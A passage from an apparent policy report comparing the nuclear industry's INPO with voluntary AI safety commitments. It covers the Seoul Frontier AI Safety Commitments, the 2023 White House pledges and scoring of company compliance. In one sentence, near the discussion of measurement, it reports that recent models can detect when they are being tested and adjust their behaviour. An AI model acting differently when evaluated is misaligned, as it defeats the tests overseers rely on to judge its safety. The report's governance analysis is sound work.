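INPO and the industry jointly write "performance objectives", which describe a well-run plant and often go beyond federal rules. A team that includes engineers from other utilities periodically visits each plant to assess how well it meets them. In 2006, the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for such short assignments. Others come for 18 to 24 months, and these longer loans supplied about a third of INPO's technical staff. The arrangement has changed little since. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports a permanent staff of 300 and about 60 people on loan. Borrowed engineers know how a plant runs today, and they take home ideas from the plants they inspect.

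The inspectors record findings and recommendations under each objective, then present them to the utility's executives at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall numerical grade. In the 1980s the worst grade was 5, which INPO called "marginal". INPO tells the member its grade but does not publish it, and members may not pass the reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage. However, INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read the results on site, and if its inspectors find a defect that federal rules require the utility to report, INPO must make sure somebody reports it.

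INPO's board in 2007 consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, so a utility executive who resists INPO is resisting his peers. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, a procedure approved by the board calls for INPO's chief executive to raise the matter with the utility's chief executive, then if necessary with its board of directors. The last step is suspension, which INPO had never used by 2007.

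Insurance gives these steps financial consequences. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it insures. The utilities authorise INPO to show NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. It is unclear how much a bad grade by itself raises the premium. According to Captive International, NEIL can also charge its members further premiums retrospectively, so a careful utility may have to help pay for a careless one's losses.

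The example in the first section shows why this matters. Following the rules cost a firm 20 and membership was worth 30, so the club had to catch two thirds of shirkers. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that losing its insurance would cost the operator 500 because the plant could not run uninsured. The required chance of detection falls to 20/500, or 4%. But this assumes that INPO would suspend a shirker. It might not, because suspension would remove inspectors from the plant that most needed them, and an accident there would still hurt every other member.

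In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. INPO attributes these improvements to the industry's commitment to go beyond the regulations, with INPO's support. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work. Operators would have wanted both anyway for financial reasons. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

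### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for three years. Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the details in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. They are public because Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives that supervision and accountability were weak. Managers at the plant believed that headquarters would overrule them if they enforced high standards. The inspectors returned ahead of schedule in December 1985, and INPO gave the plant a 5 because its standards were so low. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter about it. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives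 privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Operators at other plants had made similar mistakes earlier, but Peach Bottom had not trained its staff on them. By October 1986 the plant had improved somewhat, and INPO gave it a 4.

The NRC had no more success with persuasion. In June 1986 it issued a report criticising the management's "defensive attitude", a senior official asked to see the company's executives, and in November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

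Those reports came from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO's inspectors. The company had hired the engineers late in 1986 to make the control room more professional. They told management what they saw, and when that failed they told the NRC. In interviews with the company, staff described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and at least one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. An inspection team that visits once a year is unlikely to catch such behavior, though INPO had identified the poor supervision that allowed it. NEIL had also required access to INPO's reports on the plant as a condition of insurance. The company arranged that access in November 1984, and the plant ran for more than two years afterward.

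After the shutdown the company asked INPO to assemble a panel of five industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. Pate told a board committee that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that headquarters had not changed how it managed its plants. The chief operating officer disagreed, telling Pate that an outside consulting firm had found the problems confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems were not confined to Peach Bottom, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before.

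In September 1987 the executives nevertheless told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called the response the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard the chairman give. According to Pate, the chief operating officer thought the hearing had gone about as expected. INPO inspected again that month and returned the grade to a 5. In December INPO asked for the records of the company's internal investigation, and the company at first refused.

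Pate's January letter bypassed the executives and went to the board. He blamed headquarters for conditions at the plant and objected that the company had removed operators and plant managers while apparently holding nobody above them accountable. He asked that copies be sent to NEIL, the utilities that co-owned the plant, and the chairman of the NRC. Austin's covering letter accepted management's responsibility but maintained that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". Five days later Austin resigned as the company's president, according to TMIA (2019), a nuclear watchdog group. A new chief executive reported on the recovery at a later NRC meeting. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, recommended that the NRC also take action against the company and its shift staff, a step INPO had no power to take.

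INPO understood the problem early and held out for changes at headquarters that it feared the NRC might not require. But it got them only once the plant was idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. Even then, INPO's strongest measure was to have its confidential findings sent to the regulator and the insurer. Peach Bottom is only one case, so it can't establish how often INPO needs the NRC's help. It is also a biased sample, because the public never hears about utilities that quietly improve after a bad grade.

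### What confidential grades cost

The argument for keeping grades secret is that people speak more freely when a mistake won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Inspectors may also write more bluntly about another utility if only its managers will read the result. This seems right, but secrecy removes only some of the reasons for hiding a problem. INPO's reports on Peach Bottom were certainly blunt, yet the company kept facts from INPO despite the promise of confidentiality, presumably because its executives had their own positions to protect.

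In exchange, outsiders lose the credential that a program should supply under club theory. People living near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not look up its grade, and investors could not use grades to favour better-run utilities. Outsiders cannot judge an operator by its membership either, since every operator is a member. INPO can do without a public credential because the public can rely instead on two informed outsiders that can act on its findings. NEIL can refuse to insure a plant, and the NRC can close it.

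A club of AI developers that copied the secrecy without those two outsiders would require much more trust. It might do better to keep incident reports confidential and publish either an overall grade for each member or a list of members that failed to fix known problems. Engineers who describe a near-miss to their counterparts at other companies need confidentiality most, and customers and governments could act on the published information. Publishing grades would still reduce candour somewhat, since managers would fight harder over each finding.

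### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) judge that industry consortia were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. They draw four lessons from each industry, based on incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. They think AI consortia could similarly use the expertise and resources of frontier firms without burdening the firms excessively. Five of their recommendations are for consortia and two are for national regulators.

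Expertise is probably the strongest part of the comparison. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that INPO worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than useless. He also thinks it will help that AI has few leading firms, since a handful could cover most of the frontier market. But the utilities founded INPO after an accident frightened them, and Victor doubts that any AI incident so far is serious enough to have the same effect.

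Competition is a bigger obstacle. American utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a utility lost no customers by showing a neighbour how to maintain a pump. Deregulation later exposed some of them to competition, but INPO reported in 2007 that they were still sharing safety information, so competition does not necessarily prevent cooperation. However, the utilities could withhold cost and marketing data. An AI developer would find it harder to protect its commercial secrets, because an inspector may need to see how a model was trained to judge whether it is safe, and rivals would like to know that most. Cooperation among competitors also invites suspicion. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name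 of safety.

For the same reasons, Victor expects few AI firms to lend out their key employees. He would instead hire concerned engineers on good salaries. That would protect trade secrets better, but INPO borrows people partly because their knowledge is current, and knowledge of frontier models goes out of date faster than knowledge of reactors. Safety is also less reliably profitable for an AI developer than for a utility. A utility can sell power on more days if its reactor is well run, while carefully testing a new model may only delay its release.

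An insurer might eventually fill NEIL's role for AI. It would face a problem that Reddy describes for both industries in a blog post on insurance. Once the possible damages exceed everything a firm owns, spending more on safety no longer reduces what the firm itself expects to lose. Retrospective premiums like NEIL's help by giving other firms a reason to prevent the loss. But AI developers would have to agree to pay for one another's accidents, and it is not obvious why a cautious developer would agree to cover a reckless one.

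The lack of a licensing regulator seems the most serious difference. An American developer needs no federal licence to train or release a model, and Victor suggests in the Los Angeles Times that the biggest problem for AI may be that the government no longer seems able to intervene credibly. Private warnings and the lowest possible grade did not persuade Philadelphia Electric to change while its reactors were running, so they would probably not persuade an AI developer that expected to lose its lead by slowing down.

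Advanced-reactor companies are now a test of whether new firms will join INPO voluntarily. Nine companies are taking part in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, and Camacho found that only one of them had entered INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of these companies are years from generating electricity, and some may join later, as TerraPower did in July 2026, when it became the first advanced-reactor company to be a full member. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chairman has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

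## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to decide in advance how much risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level. This was a stricter promise on paper than Responsible Care or ISO 14001, which set no limit on their members' emissions. But the commitments had no equivalent of INPO, and no inspectors, grades or procedure for dealing with a member that ignored them.

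### What the companies promised

AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. The longest group concerns risk. Companies must assess a frontier model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how they will stay below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk down. The other two outcomes are accountability and transparency. For accountability, companies must assign roles and resources internally. For transparency, they must tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase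 risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether a company did this, but almost everything else depends on the company's own judgment. The company chooses its thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and then decides whether a model has reached one and whether its safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore keep the strictest promise in the document indefinitely by setting its thresholds high enough. The signatories did agree to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations, which should at least make unreasonable thresholds easier to recognize.

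They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do. None of these practices has a deadline, which became important when Google released a model in 2025.

### Joining, checking and leaving

The commitments contain no admission test, fee or application procedure. The original signatories ranged from OpenAI and Google to Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four companies to its list: the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) reported the additions, but the responsible ministry did not respond to its requests for comment, so it is unclear how the four joined or whether anyone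 else had asked to.

The commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A signatory whose models lag well behind the leaders arguably has little to do beyond publishing a framework, yet it appears on the same list as Anthropic and OpenAI.

The commitments don't assign anyone to check whether companies comply. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their frameworks. A company could satisfy the second requirement by stating that no outsiders take part. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the institutional design of voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest. It includes them because they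 are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems.

At the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

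The commitments also contain no procedure for removing a member, and the sponsors do not appear to have created one since. As of June 2026, the change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had two entries, one for the original publication and one for the four additions. No company had been removed, including those that missed the deadline for a framework. Neither government appears to have publicly rebuked a signatory, though a rebuke is harder to rule out than a removal.

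### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, keeps a public list of the frameworks. The table combines this list with other evidence of when each company published its framework. The last column draws on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which examined whether each policy had conditions for halting a model's deployment, development, or both. The four companies that joined in February 2025 are at the bottom.

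| Signatory | Framework published | By the Paris summit? | Conditions for halting, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Deployment |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Both |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | Probably | Neither |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Both |
| Google | By August 2024 | Yes | Both |
| IBM | Only a summary of existing practices | No | – |
| Inflection AI | None | No | – |
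| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Both |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Both |
| Mistral AI | None | No | – |
| Naver | By March 2025 | Probably | Deployment |
| OpenAI | 2023 | Yes | Both |
| Samsung | Only a framework for on-device AI | No | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | No | – |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | In draft | Deployment |
| Zhipu AI | None | No | – |
| 01.AI | None | No | – |
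| Magic | By March 2025 | Probably | Development |
| MiniMax | None | No | – |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Probably not | Development |

Some of the dates are approximate. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already included frameworks from Cohere, Magic and Naver, as well as those that other companies released around the summit, but listed NVIDIA among the companies without one. NVIDIA therefore probably missed the deadline, though it had joined the commitments only three days earlier.

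Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. METR (2025) had already counted twelve in March 2025, and the number was the same in December, so no signatory that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks had published one by the end of the year. There is no clear sign of a thirteenth in 2026. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) called global compliance "patchy" in October 2025 and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

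The deadline nevertheless seems to have had an effect. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't evidence of this, because they had frameworks before the Seoul summit and would presumably have kept them without it. But Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs around the Paris summit, according to Wildeford, who attended it and describes it in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Five companies on two continents are unlikely to have independently chosen the same time to publish. Requiring a single public document in time for a public event may have been the most effective part of the commitments.

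The documents vary widely in substance. Only six of the twelve contained conditions for halting both development and deployment, although the Seoul pledge covers both. Cohere's had neither, and concentrated on risks such as malware and discriminatory decisions. xAI's framework described procedures that the company "may utilize". Google, OpenAI and most of the others set capability thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

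The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies nine days after the deadline. It concluded that ten had not fully kept the promise and gave six an F. The highest grade was a B-, which Anthropic received. The table also shows six original signatories without a full framework, presumably the same companies that received an F. The other four that fell short, including Meta and xAI, had published something that the group judged inadequate. The group also found risk thresholds vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

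In club theory's terms, the Seoul commitments combine a stringent standard with almost no "sword", meaning monitoring and enforcement. But because each company writes its own thresholds, each decides how stringent the standard is in practice.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that the company had run safety tests, and that a model card would come with the full launch. By then, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

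Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations and reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new version mentioned outside testers without naming any. Fortune (2025) had reported earlier in April that Google would not say whether the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had examined the model, though Google had given it previous Gemini models to test.

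In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose which outside bodies test each model and when. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a company spokesperson's response that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and others. But TIME established that the institute had received the model only after its release. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were testers.

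The purpose of the commitments strongly supports the letter's case, but their wording supports it less. A safety report that arrives a month late can't help anyone decide whether to use the model during that month. But the signatories didn't say when they would report their models' capabilities and limitations. They promised to explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment, but not to name those outsiders for each model. They also didn't define deployment, which allowed Google to argue that an experimental release didn't count. Responsible Care's pollution code was similarly vague. Because nobody has the authority to interpret the Seoul commitments, Google and its critics could both claim to be right, and the dispute ended unresolved.

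Some companies did worse than Google. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's first one. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool was also 22 days late, and the company declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model because OpenAI had more capable ones. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Outside volunteers who enforce a pledge will tend to target the members they can reach, who may not be the ones shirking most.

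Even so, their pressure led Google to tell a journalist when the British institute had received the model and who else had tested it. Google had earlier declined to answer such questions.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and received the best grade from The Midas Project. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the policy's promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* records nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

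Anthropic responded to the loss of the pledge with a comprehensive rewrite built on what it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It presumably added the new condition because a developer without a lead would slow only itself down by pausing, and leave the frontier to companies that might be less careful. This is a serious argument, since the world wouldn't obviously be safer if the most cautious developer stopped while the rest carried on. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Wildeford had described this a year earlier as a prisoner's dilemma.

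Whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them, and nobody is responsible for deciding which reading is correct. The pledge not to develop a model with unmanageable risks contains no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up. But the signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes in public, and those approaches are detailed in the same eight paragraphs as the pledge. On a generous reading, a company may therefore rewrite even the pledge and still comply if it gives reasons. On a strict reading, which fits the word "commit" better, a company may change its methods but must still stop if the risks are unmanageable.

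Club theory would have predicted trouble with this promise in particular. The example in the first section had a member that nets 10 a year from belonging to a club. If it gives next year's money nine tenths of the weight of this year's, all its future membership is worth

$$10 + 9 + 8.1 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-0.9} = 100.$$

The member would therefore refuse a pause that cost it more than 100, even if the club were certain to catch it and expel it permanently. For a company that values next year's money at half of this year's, the limit is 20. These numbers are invented, but delaying a leading model by months would surely cost a developer far more than its place on a government list is worth. Better monitoring cannot fix this, so a club that wants its members to pause has to offer them something much more valuable or get their competitors to pause as well.

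### What signing is worth

Signatories get very little that outsiders cannot also get. Anyone can read the commitments, copy them and publish a safety framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that closely resemble the Seoul ones. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that never signed in Seoul, went further in 2025. With Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, it published a detailed risk management framework and the results of tests on a range of Chinese and foreign models, which was more than the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had done.

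Only the listing itself is exclusive to signatories, and it is weak evidence of a company's conduct. Someone who knows only that a company signed can infer about a 60% chance that it has published a framework. Checking METR's list takes no longer and shows whether it has. Independent trackers have in effect replaced the credential, and they cost the companies nothing.

Unsurprisingly, then, evidence of rewards is hard to find. No customer, insurer or investor is known to have offered signatories better terms, and there is no sign that job applicants prefer them because they signed. Researchers worried about safety may well prefer some employers to others, but they can compare Anthropic's policy with xAI's without knowing that both companies signed. Governments gave the signatories publicity. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promised in the UK government's *Historic first as companies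 spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability. But California's new law on safety frameworks applies to large frontier developers whether or not they signed.

Courts might take more interest. Wildeford points out that judges in negligence cases often ask what similar companies usually do, so a widely followed voluntary practice can become part of what the law counts as reasonable care. This gives companies an incentive to follow the practice, but it isn't a benefit of membership, because a court could hold a non-signatory to the same standard. A signatory may even be worse off if a claimant can show that the company ignored its own published framework.

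The clearest difference in treatment is that critics have held signatories to their word. The Midas Project graded only companies that had signed, and the parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking a promise because it was a signatory. Nobody can accuse DeepSeek of breaching the Seoul commitments, because it did not sign them. This seems perverse, since it penalizes companies for joining, but it also gives the commitments some value to everyone else. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted when the companies signed that the commitments would help the public judge whether each was doing enough for safety, and they have given the public a standard for doing so.

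The leading companies could sign easily because they were already doing most of what they promised. For the others, signing required little of them, and staying away might have looked bad when the hosts were inviting the best-known names in the industry. Companies might also have hoped that signing would discourage stricter rules.

### Green's defence of weak clubs

The best reason not to dismiss such an arrangement is Green's argument that pseudo-clubs can be politically useful, even though she accepts that their participants gain hardly any reputation from taking part. Pseudo-clubs have fluid membership, small benefits that may not be excludable, and little or no enforcement. The Seoul commitments match this description closely, except that a government keeps the list of members, so a company can't simply declare itself one.

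Her main example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards for measuring an organisation's emissions. Two non-profits created it and put it online for free. Companies that use it receive no label and face no penalty for using it badly, yet it became the basis for nearly every other standard for measuring a company's emissions. She also cites CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects climate data from more than 5,000 organisations, including 81% of the world's 500 largest companies. CDP scores them on the quality of their data and lowers the score if their reports aren't verified.

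Green attributes this success to the weakness of the rules. A company unsure whether it can meet a standard will stay away from a club that punishes failure, but it risks little by joining one that doesn't. Loose ties also spread practices further, because a broad group of organisations that barely know one another has more outside contacts than a close-knit one. And a measurement standard, like the telephone, becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Once most companies count emissions in the same way, a government that wants to regulate them doesn't have to invent a method or make much of the industry switch to a new one. By 2015 at least eight countries required companies to report emissions, and four of them appeared to have based their rules on the Protocol.

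At first, companies only have to agree on how to measure emissions, which is fairly easy because everyone gains from a common method. Reducing emissions is harder because each company would rather leave it to the others. Green does not think pseudo-clubs can solve this second problem. She writes that "governments will have to finish the job" and acknowledges that companies may use weak clubs to prevent the regulation needed to do so.

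Safety frameworks have spread roughly as her argument would predict. METR could compare only three in August 2024, but there were twelve by the following March. The twelve have similar structures, and all include measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model and a procedure for updating the policy. Practical knowledge has spread too. The non-profit SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as SaferAI's founder explains in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). Shanghai AI Lab tested its models with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the Chinese commitments on red-teaming and transparency used similar language to the Seoul ones. Elmgren and colleagues note that some of the companies behind the Chinese pledge, including DeepSeek, were missing from a second round in 2025. A reader replied below their article that the second round was only a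 work plan, and that DeepSeek and others had already reported how they implemented the first.

Lawmakers have also begun to do what Green says governments must. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework with many of the same elements, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for measurable tiers of risk. Both came within two years of the Seoul summit. The timing doesn't prove that the commitments caused the laws, since lawmakers could have copied Anthropic's policy without them. But several large companies had adopted such policies by the time lawmakers were drafting, which must have made it harder to argue that the requirement was unworkable.

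The comparison is weakest on measurement, which is central to Green's argument. Two companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol can both report tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an investor can compare their figures. AI developers have agreed on the topics a safety framework should cover, but not on a unit of measurement. OpenAI, for example, places a model in its "High" category for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model would add, compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft defines its own "High" level by how far a model helps people with different amounts of training. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, and an outsider could not convert one result into the other.

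A common unit would also be harder to create for AI. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, whereas measuring emissions does not change them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol also had more than a decade to spread before Green assessed it, and Wildeford, who sees voluntary commitments as a normal first step towards regulation, doubts that there will be that much time for AI.

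There is also some evidence of the risk Green acknowledges. Peter Kyle, who became British technology secretary in July 2024, had said during that year's election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to align itself with the Trump administration. That explanation doesn't involve the Seoul commitments, so they may not have caused the delay. But they gave ministers something to cite when asked about mandatory rules, as the technology ministry had done on the day the companies signed.

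## Pledges made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

On 21 July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. The Trump administration obtained a much shorter pledge from six companies in September 2026. Neither pledge assigned anyone to check whether the companies kept it. However, researchers have since scored every company that signed the 2023 commitments, and some lawyers think American consumer-protection law could supply the penalty that the pledges lack.

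### The eight commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on each commitment as of the end of 2024. The table gives the averages. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
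|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models, with outside experts as well as staff, for risks such as weapons, hacking and self-replication | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about dangers with governments and one another, and join a forum for safety standards | 53% |
| Model weight security | Guard unreleased weights against theft, including by employees | 17% or 23% |
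| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children, and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 35% |

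Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model, presumably because few of them expected to overtake GPT-4. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

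In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its promise. The Seoul commitments later closed this gap, at least on paper. Ee and O'Brien also doubted that the pledges would have much force without legislation. The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no way to monitor them and asked for no progress reports.

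### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. An indicator might be whether a company restricts its model weights to staff who need access. They searched each of the 16 companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship.

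Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is respectable but not impressive. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53%. The next table groups the companies by when they signed and whether they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

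| Signed | Forum member? | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Yes | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
| July 2023 | No | Inflection 37% | 37% |
| September 2023 | No | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 37% or 40%, Palantir 37% or 47%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | No | Apple 13% | 13% |

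The published figures for Scale AI and Palantir conflict. In the text of the study, Palantir is one of 11 companies that scored zero on model weight security, which makes the average 17%. In the detailed scores, Palantir has full marks, which makes the average 23%. The lower average is probably right, because Wang and colleagues write that no company got full marks. Model weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment with either average.

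OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest scores for weight security given in the text, at only 67%. Third-party reporting was the next weakest area, and eight companies scored zero on it. Those scores are harder to excuse than the low ones for weight security, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has a strong reason to advertise the rewards.

On the individual indicators, all 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

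### Why the Forum's members came out on top

The six highest scorers among the 16 companies were the six members of the Forum. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this happening would be one in 8,008. Membership and scores are connected, but the study can't show that joining the Forum made any company behave better.

Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. This largely repeats the previous finding, since six of the seven early signatories were Forum members and the seventh, Inflection, scored below the September average.

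The most likely explanation is a selection effect based on what the companies do. The White House wrote the commitments with frontier developers in mind, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. Company size seems to matter less. Apple and Nvidia are very large but scored 13% and 50%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

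Causation may also run the other way. The commitments required signatories to establish or join a forum for safety standards, and five days after the announcement Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum. Founding it was partly a way of keeping the pledge. Companies could also earn a point on one indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and all six members and Stability AI received it. That point is worth about three percentage points, so it explains little of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and non-members.

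The Forum may still have helped, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet their commitments. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024 and scored lowest of the six. This could equally be because membership helps gradually or because the founders were keener from the start. Wang and colleagues scored the companies at a single date. Scoring them before and after they joined, as King and Lenox did with chemical plants' emissions, could reveal more.

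### What public evidence misses

Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish proof of what they had done, so a score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise in private. This matters most for model weight security, where a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

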